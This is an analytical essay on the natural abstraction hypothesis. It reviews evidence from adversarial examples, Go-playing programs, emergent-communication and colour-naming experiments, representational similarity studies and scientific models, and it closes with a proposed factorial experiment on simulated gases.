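In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made invisible alterations to each photograph in a training set until a network assigned it to another, randomly chosen category, then gave it that category's label. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained only on this set correctly classified about 63% of ordinary photographs, when guessing would have scored 10%. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify real cats and frogs.

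Networks rely on useful patterns in photographs that people don't notice. This counts against the claim that networks use only human concepts, but it isn't clear how much it counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The patterns could be quirks of one collection of photographs, in which case they would stop being useful elsewhere. They could also be natural latents that people miss. An experimenter could check whether separate patches of a picture each reveal the same pattern, and whether that pattern still predicts the category in photographs from another source.

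Defenders of the hypothesis often reply that better networks have concepts closer to human ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks to withstand small alterations to images. These networks relied on features that people could recognise much more easily, but they were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The training also favoured human-like features, because the researchers chose alterations too small for people to notice, so the networks had to ignore details that people can't see.

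The evidence that capability alone closes the gap between machine and human concepts is mixed. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that larger vision networks matched human odd-one-out choices hardly any better than smaller ones, and that the training data and objective mattered much more. Networks trained on very large datasets generally did best, especially those trained on images with text. These networks made almost no mistakes on choices where people nearly always agree, while networks trained on the smaller ImageNet dataset made many. But people produced the text and labels used in training, so this improvement isn't clearly due to capability.

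*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of a picture that 84 networks relied on with the parts that people relied on. Beyond a certain point, the more accurate networks agreed less with people. Training networks to use the same parts of the picture as people do reversed this trend.

Training on odd-one-out judgements can also bring networks closer to people. People agree with one another on about two-thirds of these choices, and guessing would score one-third. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) describes a vision model that reached 61.7% after training on human judgements. Other models that learned from it improved by 21% to 74% relative to their original scores. The size of these improvements shows how far the models were from people without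 such training.

Recent language models do better without any such training. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated similarities much as people do, and matched them more closely than most smaller models did. Size wasn't the only factor, since several newer models with 8 to 14 billion parameters outdid the much larger GPT-3.5. The models also had trouble reproducing differences between individual people. All of them learned from human text, so testing them can't show whether a capable learner without it would form the same concepts.

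Self-taught game-playing programs avoid that problem, but the evidence from Go is less encouraging than AlphaZero's piece values. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person and learned mostly from games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it easily. It usually won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Judging whether a group of stones is safe is one of the first skills a beginner learns. KataGo's version of that concept agrees with the human one in almost every ordinary game but differs in positions that were rare in its training.

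## Whether artificial agents invent languages that divide the world as ours do

AlphaZero and KataGo formed their concepts without human text, but only about board games. Researchers can study everyday concepts in a similar way by letting artificial agents invent a code for talking about colours or photographs. They call such a code an emergent language. The agents usually learn it through a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A typical round has four steps:

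1. The sender sees a target, such as a photograph of a dog.
2. It sends one or more symbols, which have no meaning at the start of training.
3. The receiver gets the message and several candidates, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both agents receive a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

This game is well suited to testing the natural abstraction hypothesis because the agents need no human text, and an experimenter can identify their categories by listing everything for which the sender uses each symbol. However, the reward pushes the sender and receiver to agree with each other, so their agreement isn't evidence of convergence. The relevant comparisons are between agents and people, and between groups of agents that have never interacted.

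### Codes that work without human words

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues built a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent saw an object, and the other had to report two of the object's properties after asking two one-symbol questions and getting two one-symbol answers. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned the task almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on the remaining objects, where guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.

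| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Code the agents invented | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | Serial numbers for whole objects | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | Symbols whose meaning depends on the question and the round | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between answers | One symbol for each property, and consistent symbols for its values | 74.4% |

The second setting gave the agents exactly enough symbols to use one for each property in questions and one for each value in answers, but they didn't use them that way. They invented something like human words only after Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary again and erased the answerer's memory. The researchers chose these restrictions to push the agents towards such a language.

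The agents received each object as three separate labels, so they had the human categories before the game began, even though those categories were not apparent in their codes. A strange code is therefore weak evidence that the agents using it divide the world differently from us.

Bouchacourt and Baroni's *How agents see things* (2018) also examined the agents' internal representations. Both agents saw the same two photographs of different kinds of object, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. The photographs covered 463 concepts, and the agents received them as the output of an image classifier that had already learned human categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's, the receiver's and the classifier's representations. After training, the two agents' similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but only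 0.33 with the classifier's. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the classifier and −0.27 in the sender, while the figures for a cabin and a telephone were 0.02 and 0.94 respectively.

In a second version of the game, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the agents could not rely on the details of one picture. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The sender's representations of photographs from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, became slightly more alike, but they still matched the classifier's poorly.

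Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random numbers. Agents trained on the first version still found the target 95% of the time, and those trained on the second 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the target was switched to the other member of a random pair, the sender nearly always changed its symbol. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison between the two inputs rather than the kind of thing either one is.

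Success on noise is weaker evidence that agents lack human concepts than it looks. An agent could use a human concept by comparing photographs according to how furry the animals are, and the same formula could still rank two lists of random numbers. The avocado result is stronger evidence, because an agent with anything like a concept of avocados shouldn't treat two similar pictures of them as opposites.

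Agents can also win by computing a short code from low-level details of an image, perhaps even from single pixels. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such codes to hashes, short strings that identify files without describing their contents.

Common words tend to be short in human languages, but artificial agents can invent languages in which they are long. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, gave a sender 1,000 different inputs, some far more common than others, and allowed messages of up to 30 symbols. The agents used the longest messages for the most common inputs. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender faced no penalty for length. When Chaabouni and colleagues added one, common inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages. Because the inputs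 arrived as 1,000 separate items, the experiment tests how agents encode inputs but not how they categorise them.

### Colour words within and between populations

Experiments with colour have produced more encouraging results. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme simulated populations of ten agents that saw samples from 1,269 standard colour chips. In one experiment, each agent learned on its own to tell a chip from three others. In another, the agents also named chips for one another and strengthened the categories and words that led to success.

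Agents in both experiments learned categories good enough to tell the chips apart. Steels and Belpaeme scored how much two agents' categories differed, with 0 for identical sets. The average difference within a population was more than 9 among agents that learned alone and between 0.3 and 0.55 among agents that talked. But agents from separate talking populations still differed by 3.8 to 6.1, roughly ten times as much as agents within the same one.

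Separate populations had the same senses, goals and supply of colours but still settled on different categories, so the agents within each population agreed mainly because they talked to one another. However, the agents were very narrow learners, and the colour chips did not appear in the proportions found in nature, so there was little for the populations to converge on. In a published commentary, *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, Jameson objected that the simulation left out much of the variation in how people perceive colour.

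Steels and Belpaeme also tried colours from photographs of nature and of cities. With these colours, agents that learned alone agreed more closely, though far from completely. To compare each set of colours with human colour categories, the researchers divided it into 11 groups with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups correlated with the human categories at 0.62 for nature, 0.58 for cities and 0.56 for colours drawn at random. Most of the match therefore came from something other than the mix of colours in the environment.

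### The trade-off between simplicity and accuracy

A vocabulary with one word for every shade would be precise but unwieldy, and one with a single word for all colours would be simple but useless. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, proposed that languages balance these two pressures as well as possible. Let U be the actual colour, M the speaker's slightly blurred impression of it, and W the word. The best vocabulary minimises

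I(M;W) − βI(U;W).

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's impression. I(U;W) is its accuracy, the number of bits the word carries about the colour itself for the listener. β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

Suppose there are four equally common shades: scarlet, crimson, navy and azure. The speaker never confuses a red with a blue, but a quarter of the time mistakes one red for the other, or one blue for the other. The last column of the table gives the value of the formula when β is 1.1, and lower values are better.

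| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Complexity − 1.1 × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for reds, one for blues | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and azure | 1 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | 0.69 |

"Red" and "blue" make the best vocabulary here. Four words double the complexity but add little accuracy, because the speaker often can't tell the shades apart. Among these options, four words are best only when β is above about 5.3.

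The human data come from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that these languages are close to the theoretical limit, so they could gain hardly any accuracy without becoming more complex. Differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages.

*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether neural networks would reach the same balance. A sender network saw one of the 330 chips and chose one of 1,024 words, and a receiver network used the word to pick the chip from a pair. Nothing in the training rewarded simple vocabularies. In the 60 runs that reached at least 95% success, the networks' vocabularies were about as close to the limit as human ones. The complexity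 of the networks' vocabularies ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as in human languages.

The networks could have won every round with vocabularies of higher complexity (at least 3.1 to 5.4 bits, depending on how similar the two chips could be). Even the most successful networks stayed below 2.7 bits and lost 1–5% of the rounds. They never used fewer than three words, even when two would have been enough, just as human languages with only two colour terms are very rare. Chaabouni and colleagues could not explain this last similarity.

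They traced the simplicity to the use of separate words. When they let the sender transmit blends of symbols during training, the vocabularies became more complex, and with the smoothest blends they also became clearly less efficient. Giving the sender a larger network made its vocabulary simpler, so the simplicity wasn't due to a lack of computing power. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also reached a near-optimal balance, using a game in which the receiver has to reconstruct the colour from the word alone.

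These experiments can't support discreteness, because the game gives the sender a limited set of separate words. The sender therefore has to divide colours into categories, even if the colours blend smoothly into one another.

### Efficient vocabularies unlike any human language

Human languages differ in where they divide colours, and many use one word for both green and blue. Matching the efficiency of human languages is therefore much easier than matching their boundaries. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced round a circle, and a speaker is equally likely to mistake each for either of its neighbours. One vocabulary groups red with yellow and green with blue, while another groups yellow with green and blue with red. The two are equally simple and accurate, but knowing which word the first would use for a colour gives no information about which word the second would use.

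In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) found that such alternatives are common. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing the centres of colour categories at random. These tended to be more efficient than human vocabularies, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the World Color Survey. Carlsson and colleagues also note that the categories in Chaabouni and colleagues' colour game differed somewhat from human ones.

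They then looked for a process that produces vocabularies that are both efficient and human-like. In their simulation, a new sender learns from 300 examples of the previous sender's colour names, plays the signalling game with a new receiver, and passes on examples of its own names. After up to 250 generations, the vocabularies were highly efficient and tended to resemble human ones more than the random vocabularies did. Even when agents had 100 words available, their vocabularies ended up within the human range of complexity. Neither learning from a previous generation nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

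But all these agents received colours in a form based on human vision. Their inputs were coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. In Carlsson and colleagues' game, the reward also depended on that distance. When Steels and Belpaeme clustered the same photographs in CIELAB and in a similar space, CIELUV, the resulting categories differed considerably. Human vision may also largely explain why real languages name colours in similar ways. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) attributes the common patterns to a perceptual bias that cultural transmission magnifies.

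A stronger test of human-compatibility would derive colour categories from how useful they are in the world. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* attempts this by looking for the colour words that would best help someone identify photographed objects, such as apples and bananas, from their average colour. It reports some success in finding distinct colour classes, but also shortcomings. But photographs record colour in three bands suited to human eyes. An experimenter could avoid this by using Steels and Belpaeme's colour chips, whose reflected light has been measured at each wavelength, and giving the agents receptors unlike ours.

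Colour may also be a poor guide to other concepts, as Harnad (2005) argued in *Language and the game of life*, a reply to Steels and Belpaeme. Colours form a continuum, whereas few things are halfway between a dog and a chair. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the efficiency account to animals and household containers, but its evidence is about human languages and doesn't show that agents would invent the same words for cups and bottles.

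### Language models naming colours

Language models have already learned human colour words, but they can use them differently than people do. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports that GPT-4 mostly chose "turquoise" for 46 colour chips, while people mostly chose it for 15.

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to name the 330 colour chips in English. The models received each colour as three numbers or, if they could process images, as a coloured square. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally did better, and Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system. Llama 3.3 70B matched English poorly, despite its size and instruction training.

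Two other models, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, divided colours in ways that looked more like other languages in the World Color Survey. This is weak evidence of shared categories, even though few of those languages can have contributed much text to the models' training. With 110 languages to choose from, some resemblance is likely. By Carlsson and colleagues' measure, 62% of randomly generated vocabularies were reasonably close to at least one of them.

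Imel and Zaslavsky then tested whether the models would reorganise a meaningless vocabulary. They assigned invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to colours at random and showed a model a small sample of these pairings. The model labelled all 330 colour chips, and a sample of its labels became the examples in the next prompt. Each repetition represents a generation learning the language from the previous generation.

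Such chains are useful because they reveal learners' biases. Each generation sees only some of the vocabulary and guesses the rest, and these guesses gradually replace the original pattern. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that a chain of ideal learners with the same prior expectations ends up reflecting those expectations, whatever language it began with.

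The models made the random vocabularies more efficient and more human-like, as people had in an earlier experiment with 20 chains of 13 generations each. However, only Gemini 2.0 produced the range of complexity seen in the human chains. The other models drifted towards very simple vocabularies, a known risk when nobody has to communicate with the words, since a language with few distinctions is the easiest to pass on. The people and Gemini didn't have to communicate with the words either, so their richer vocabularies must reflect something about the learners.

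Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models share a human-like bias towards efficiency, rather than just copying patterns from their training data. The invented words prevent a model from simply repeating English colour names, but it has still learned from human text which colours belong together, and that could guide how it extends "tovo" to new chips. The colour codes aren't neutral either, because they describe mixtures of red, green and blue light for screens that people look at. The result is good evidence that some language models can organise colours as people do, but weak evidence that a learner without human data would.

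### Larger populations and richer scenes

Recent experiments use larger groups and more realistic pictures. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), agents communicate by sketching the target, and agents from larger populations are better understood by agents they have never trained with. Being understood by strangers is much better evidence of convergence than being understood by a training partner. But a sketch can resemble its object, so a stranger might recognise it without dividing the world into the same categories.

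*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trains populations of ten agents for two million rounds on pictures that include faces and everyday scenes. It measures how likely two agents are to use the same symbol for the same scene. This shows whether a population has settled on a common language, but the agents could get a perfect score using categories that no person would recognise. Agents also don't always need common meanings to work together. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents in separate environments learn to coordinate without being understood.

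In *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), the receiver uses the sender's message to pick one photograph out of 128, and an image generator then helps show what information about the pictures the messages carry. The sender can use eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256, enough for 64 bits, but the task requires only 7. With so much spare capacity, the game itself gives the agents little reason to invent compact, reusable words.

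Both of these experiments with everyday scenes use DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a huge collection of photographs. DINOv2 learned without category labels, so it is a better starting point than the classifier in Bouchacourt and Baroni's study. But any human-like categories in the agents' language may come from DINOv2 rather than from the game. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes a similar criticism of earlier experiments with fixed vision networks, which show how a language relates to the agents' input but not how the agents' own perception develops. A control would be to cluster DINOv2's representations and check whether the agents' words match human categories any better than the clusters do.

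### Pressures that researchers add

Researchers have usually made invented languages more human-like by adding a pressure for that purpose. Kottur and colleagues restricted vocabulary and memory to get separate words for separate properties. Carlsson and colleagues combined communication with learning across generations to look for a process that would produce human-like colour names. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* trains agents to balance success in the game against how informative and how complex their messages are. The informativeness and complexity aims come from the theory of human vocabularies that the agents are then compared with. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) goes further and starts its agents with human colour names. They learn to use more informative words when the colours are harder to tell apart, as people do, but some of their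 words drift in meaning.

The main exception is Chaabouni and colleagues' colour game, where agents developed efficient vocabularies although the researchers rewarded only success in the game. But this result depended on the agents having to use separate words.

Results can still be informative when a pressure was added on purpose. Most animals and machines have limited memory, and speaking takes effort, so agents that become more human-like under these pressures may show why human languages look as they do. But to test the hypothesis, the pressures have to apply to the learners it is about. Two AI systems could exchange long lists of numbers with little effort, and would then face much less pressure than people to settle on a few simple words.

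## Separating the shared world from shared data and shared design

Agents may invent similar languages because researchers put them under the same pressures, and comparisons of large networks have a similar problem. Two learners may agree because the world has one good set of variables, or because they share training data, an architecture (how a network's parts are arranged and connected), an objective (what the training rewards) or labels supplied by people. Most of the networks compared so far share several of these.

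In the table, an arrow means "influences".

| Shared cause | How it could produce agreement | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| World | One world → different data → the same variables | Keep the world the same and change everything else |
| Data | One collection of text or pictures → both learners, including the collection's quirks | Same architecture and objective, data from different sources |
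| Architecture | One design → the same choice among equally accurate solutions | Same data and objective, different designs |
| Objective | One goal → both learners keep the same distinctions and drop the rest | Same data and architecture, different goals |
| Human labels | Human categories → labels or captions → both learners | Same pictures with human labels, with other labels and with none |

Separating the world from the data is the hardest, because networks with no training examples in common can still have related data. For example, the same volunteers chose the topics in any two halves of Wikipedia. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that fully independent data is unattainable for today's large models, since Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code and books. It relies partly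 on comparisons between image networks and language models, whose training examples hardly overlap. But their data can still be related, because people often choose what to photograph and what to write about for the same reasons.

### Changing the objective

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision networks on 23 image datasets, from pets to medical scans. They used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of networks on each dataset, then tested whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also the most alike on another. For example, if three pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on pets and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on scans, the networks are less alike on scans, but the pattern is perfectly consistent, with a correlation of 1.

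Similarities between networks measured on one set of pictures had an average correlation of 0.76 with those measured on another. They were most consistent for networks trained without labels or captions and least consistent for those trained on labelled pictures. Architecture and size made little difference. Networks trained on captioned pictures were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture.

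The training objective and the training data were hard to separate, because none of the networks trained on captions had used ImageNet and all those trained on its largest version had used labels. Ciernik and colleagues therefore compared six networks that combined three objectives with two architectures. The objective still mattered most, but the six networks had different training data. The researchers also compared two versions of each of four architectures, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. The versions trained on places had more consistent similarities, so the data matters too, at least when it is narrow.

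The study measures how well a pattern of similarities carries over, which is different from convergence, but one of its results bears on convergence more directly. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had dissimilar representations, while on narrower sets, such as flowers, accurate networks usually had similar ones. There seem to be several ways to classify varied photographs accurately, perhaps because the background often reveals what the object is. Networks can therefore succeed at sorting everyday photographs without sharing a representation, though a network that had to predict the whole scene would have fewer options.

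Shi and colleagues reached a related conclusion mathematically. They proved that in one simplified model the objective determines which kinds of similarity recur reliably between training runs, while in another the training procedure does.

Even training history can affect a network's representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network in a pair a different training history. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations differed. The difference was no smaller in five pairs that trained for five times as long. Digit classifiers are narrow learners, so this is only weak evidence against Wentworth's version of convergence.

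### Changing the architecture

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that process text in one direction with FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes it in both. Measured by CKA, the three one-way models were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted similarity better than data source did. The nearest-neighbour score did not separate the one-way models from FLAN-T5. Models with different architectures also tend to differ in training objective and kind of data, so a comparison of four models can't show which of these explains the CKA result.

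Untrained networks give a cleaner test, because they share a design but have learned nothing. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones, and concluded that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared architecture and data. The scores alone don't establish this, because training changes a network's representations so thoroughly that the similarity afterwards may have a different source. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't show how much of the similarity is due to architecture.

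Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found evidence that learning contributes to the similarity between models' representations. Across 16 language models, representations were less similar for lists of words, and for grammatical sentences made of nonsense words, than for ordinary sentences. If the similarity came only from the models' design, it would probably have been about as high for nonsense as for ordinary sentences. The result can't show whether the similarity reflects facts about the world or just patterns in written language.

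### Changing the training data

*Double Trouble* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of shared data. It compared language models with the same architecture and 310 million parameters, some trained only on English and others on English plus a second language. It measured where English concepts fell between two opposites, using 50 hand-written pairs of opposites. Adding a second language moved the concepts further than changing the random seed did, and the direction of the shift depended on which language was added.

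Models that looked well aligned on familiar English words could still disagree about concepts the researchers had held back from the alignment. This matters for any study that fits a translation between two networks and then tests it on the same words. The researchers trained only one model for each added language and did not check whether the shifts changed what the models wrote. The shifts show that the data affects the details of a concept, but both kinds of model learned from people's descriptions of the same world, so it remains unclear how much of the rest of the concept comes from the world.

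*Lost but not erased* (2026) offers a scale for such differences. It trained speech networks on different languages and compared their responses to 500 recordings. Two networks trained on the same language set the highest expected similarity, and two with no training data in common set the lowest. The lowest score need not be zero, because some speech sounds are similar across languages. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis are interested in that remaining similarity, although these networks also shared a task.

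### Models of molecules and materials

Models of matter give a broader test of learning without human examples than AlphaZero's board games do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive the position of every atom, while others receive a molecule's structure written as a string of letters or a protein's sequence. Nine of the 59 entries are ordinary language models with various prompts, but most of the others learned from no human prose.

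Models given atoms' positions and models given strings partly agreed about which small molecules were similar. Their best agreement scores were higher than the best earlier researchers had found between image and language models. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate, UMA Medium. Models with different architectures also needed similar numbers of dimensions, about five for small molecules and ten for a varied set of materials.

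This is some of the best evidence for convergence without human concepts, but the models still had a lot in common. UMA was trained on OMat24, a large set of simulated materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues also used OMat24 to measure accuracy. Any model trained on OMat24 would tend to be more accurate on that test and more similar to UMA, even if neither had learned the best description of matter. However, the trend also appeared within model families as model size increased, which is hard to explain by shared data.

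On familiar materials, the models' similarity depended more on training data than on architecture. Two models with different architectures, both trained on OMat24, were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different data. Weak models differed from one another in many ways.

The pattern reversed when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large organic molecules, which were unfamiliar to them. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, and their representations contained nearly the same limited information. The models now grouped by architecture. Learners can therefore agree because they all lack the same information, and an experimenter who measured only agreement might mistake this for convergence on the right variables.

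The Orb V3 models show how hard it is to separate the effects of design from those of the world. The laws of physics are the same whichever way a molecule is facing, and some architectures have this symmetry built in. The Orb V3 models don't, but engineers trained some of them with a penalty for breaking it. Those versions came to resemble the architectures with built-in symmetry, while versions without the penalty did not. Building in the symmetry and training for it had the same effect, and both worked because the physical world has that symmetry.

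The training data also contains some human theory. Most of the materials models learned from energies that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, and nearly all of these calculations used versions of the same approximation. The models may therefore share that approximation's errors as well as what it gets right about matter.

### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomical data comes closer to Wentworth's idea of one world seen through different senses. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used images of the same galaxies from three telescope surveys, along with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. They tested 11 families of networks, only two of them trained mainly on astronomical data. They used linear probes to measure how well each network represented a galaxy's mass, its star formation rate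 relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance.

The networks that represented these properties best also agreed most about which galaxies were neighbours, even when one network received images and the other received spectra. After calibration against chance, the trend held for neighbour agreement but not for CKA. When Borrell and colleagues deleted the directions that encoded the three properties, similarity fell in all 21 pairs of networks, whereas deleting random directions did not lower it.

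The deletion test connects the agreement to particular variables, which similarity scores alone can't do. Mass and redshift are also plausible natural latents, since astronomers can estimate them from either pictures or spectra. But the networks were far from independent. Most had been trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers converted the telescope pictures into the three colour channels that such networks take as input. The networks may have agreed partly because they had all learned the same general ways of representing bright shapes on a dark background.

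### Whether physics fixes a single description

Some critics doubt that a perfect experiment would find one set of variables, because physics doesn't supply a single coarse description of the world. Their main example is a gas, which is also the favourite example of the hypothesis's proponents. Calculating a gas's entropy in classical physics requires dividing its possible states into cells and counting them, but the motion of the molecules doesn't determine the size of the cells. Physicists also use different theories at different scales. They can treat light as rays in a camera lens, but they need wave theory at a narrow slit and some of each theory to fully explain the bright patterns at the bottom of a swimming pool.

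The critics add that observers choose what to measure. On this view, networks converge on the human-scale world as people record it, and a network trained only on, say, protein-folding data might converge on something quite different.

The point about cells is weaker than it sounds. Making every cell half as large adds a constant to the entropy, whatever the energy of the gas. Temperature depends on how fast entropy rises with energy,

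1/T = ∂S/∂E,

so the constant makes no difference to it. The point about scale is stronger, but it mostly limits the hypothesis. Natural latents are defined over chosen parts, so atoms and galaxies can have different ones, and learners would have to converge only when they model the same parts at the same scale. The point about human data is an empirical one, and the studies of language models and materials partly bear it out.

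In an online comment, one researcher replied that the order of events in the world also constrains what networks learn. The commenter had trained networks on which items tend to occur close together in time, and reported that shuffling the order destroyed 95% of the signal and that a similar approach worked on gene activity. These results appear only in the comment, and the shuffling test can't separate world from data, because human authors chose the order of the words. The experiments with hidden Markov models support the general idea better, because the experimenters set the rules for the order of events.

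*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also cites theorems that networks reaching the best possible solution have matching representations if a suitable process generated the data. Much of the critics' disagreement is about whether photographs or text come from such a process.

### Selection effects

Researchers usually compare networks that have already succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of 100 networks classify objects by shape and half by texture. Two networks picked at random use the same method about half the time. If 80% of the shape networks pass a benchmark but only 20% of the texture networks do, 40 shape networks and 10 texture networks remain. Two networks picked at random from these 50 use the same method about 68% of the time, even though no network has changed.

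Some selection for capability is necessary because the hypothesis is about capable learners, but selection becomes a problem when the benchmark is based on human categories. Developers often judge vision networks, including those trained without labels, by how well they sort ImageNet's photographs into its labelled categories. Designs that suit those categories then become popular, so human labels can influence the comparison even when every network in it trained without them.

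Researchers may also leave out networks that don't fit the trend. In Borrell and colleagues' study, similarity rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons (62%), but in only 9 of 27 for a family of vision networks called DINOv3. Without DINOv3, the figure was 51 of 69 (74%). The team left DINOv3 out of most of the later tests, saying it followed a statistically different pattern. They reported both figures and investigated the exception. Still, a trend that holds only after exceptions are removed is weaker evidence for a claim about a wide variety of learners. The 96 comparisons also reuse many of the same networks and pictures, so they provide less evidence than 96 independent trials would.

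Experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published. Wentworth, for example, never wrote up his failed attempt on the Game of Life. If 20 teams look for a trend that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of finding one by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A reader who sees only that team's paper can't tell its accidental result from a real discovery.

### A factorial test

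A factorial experiment varies several factors in every combination, so researchers can measure the effect of each. The simulation of colliding molecules suggested earlier would suit such an experiment. Researchers would simulate many equal-sized boxes of thin gas, with temperature T and density n varying independently from box to box. The natural latents over distant parts of a box, calculated before any training, should be close to T and n.

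Each network would have one of two options for each of four factors:

- **Data:** mostly hot boxes or mostly cool ones, with no box in both sets but enough overlap in temperature to test every network on familiar ground.
- **Sensor:** the positions and speeds of molecules in a patch on the left, or the time and force of each impact on the right-hand wall.
- **Goal:** predict the sensor's next readings, or predict how fast the gas would warm several metal plates.
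- **Architecture:** a transformer or a recurrent network.

Each sensor reveals both temperature and density. In the patch, the molecules' speeds give the temperature T and their number gives the density n. At the wall, the average force of an impact gives the temperature, and the rate of impacts is proportional to n√T, so the two measurements together give the density. Both goals also require T and n. The heat flowing into a plate at temperature Tₚ is roughly proportional to n√T(T − Tₚ). With only one plate, a network could use just that combination of T and n, but with several plates at different temperatures it needs both variables.

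Four factors with two options each make 16 kinds of network, and ten random seeds for each kind would give 160 networks. No network would receive human labels, so labels could not explain any agreement.

To compare two networks, the researchers would show both the same new boxes, each through its own sensors, and fit a linear translation from the first network's internal activity to the second's. They would then take the change in the first network's activity between a cool box and a hot one, translate it, and add it to the second network's activity. The score s is the share of the correct change in the second network's output that this produces. They would repeat the test for density.

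As in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, shuffling the boxes would give a chance threshold τ. Let m be the average score for pairs that differ only in their seed. The calibrated score, which now compares each pair with near-identical networks, is

c = (s − τ) / (m − τ).

If s is 0.65, τ is 0.05 and m is 0.85, then c is 0.75. Networks with random weights should score close to zero.

The researchers would publish the rules before training. They might include every network whose prediction error is within 5% of the lowest possible and report how many networks miss that cutoff. They can calculate the lowest possible error from the physics. If m is below 0.8, even near-identical learners don't agree well enough for c to be informative. For pairs that differ in all four factors, c of at least 0.7 would count as success, c below 0.3 would count as failure, and anything in between would be undecided.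 These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but publishing them first would prevent the researchers from changing them afterwards. Before it is used, the method should pass a test on networks in which the researchers have built T and n by hand.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in all four factors succeed | The networks agree without sharing data, sensors, goals or architecture, so the gas itself is the best explanation |
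| Scores drop when the data differs | The variables depend on which examples a network happened to see |
| Scores drop when the architecture differs | The design chooses between equally accurate descriptions |
| Scores drop when the sensor differs | This counts against convergence if the gap stays open as networks become more capable |
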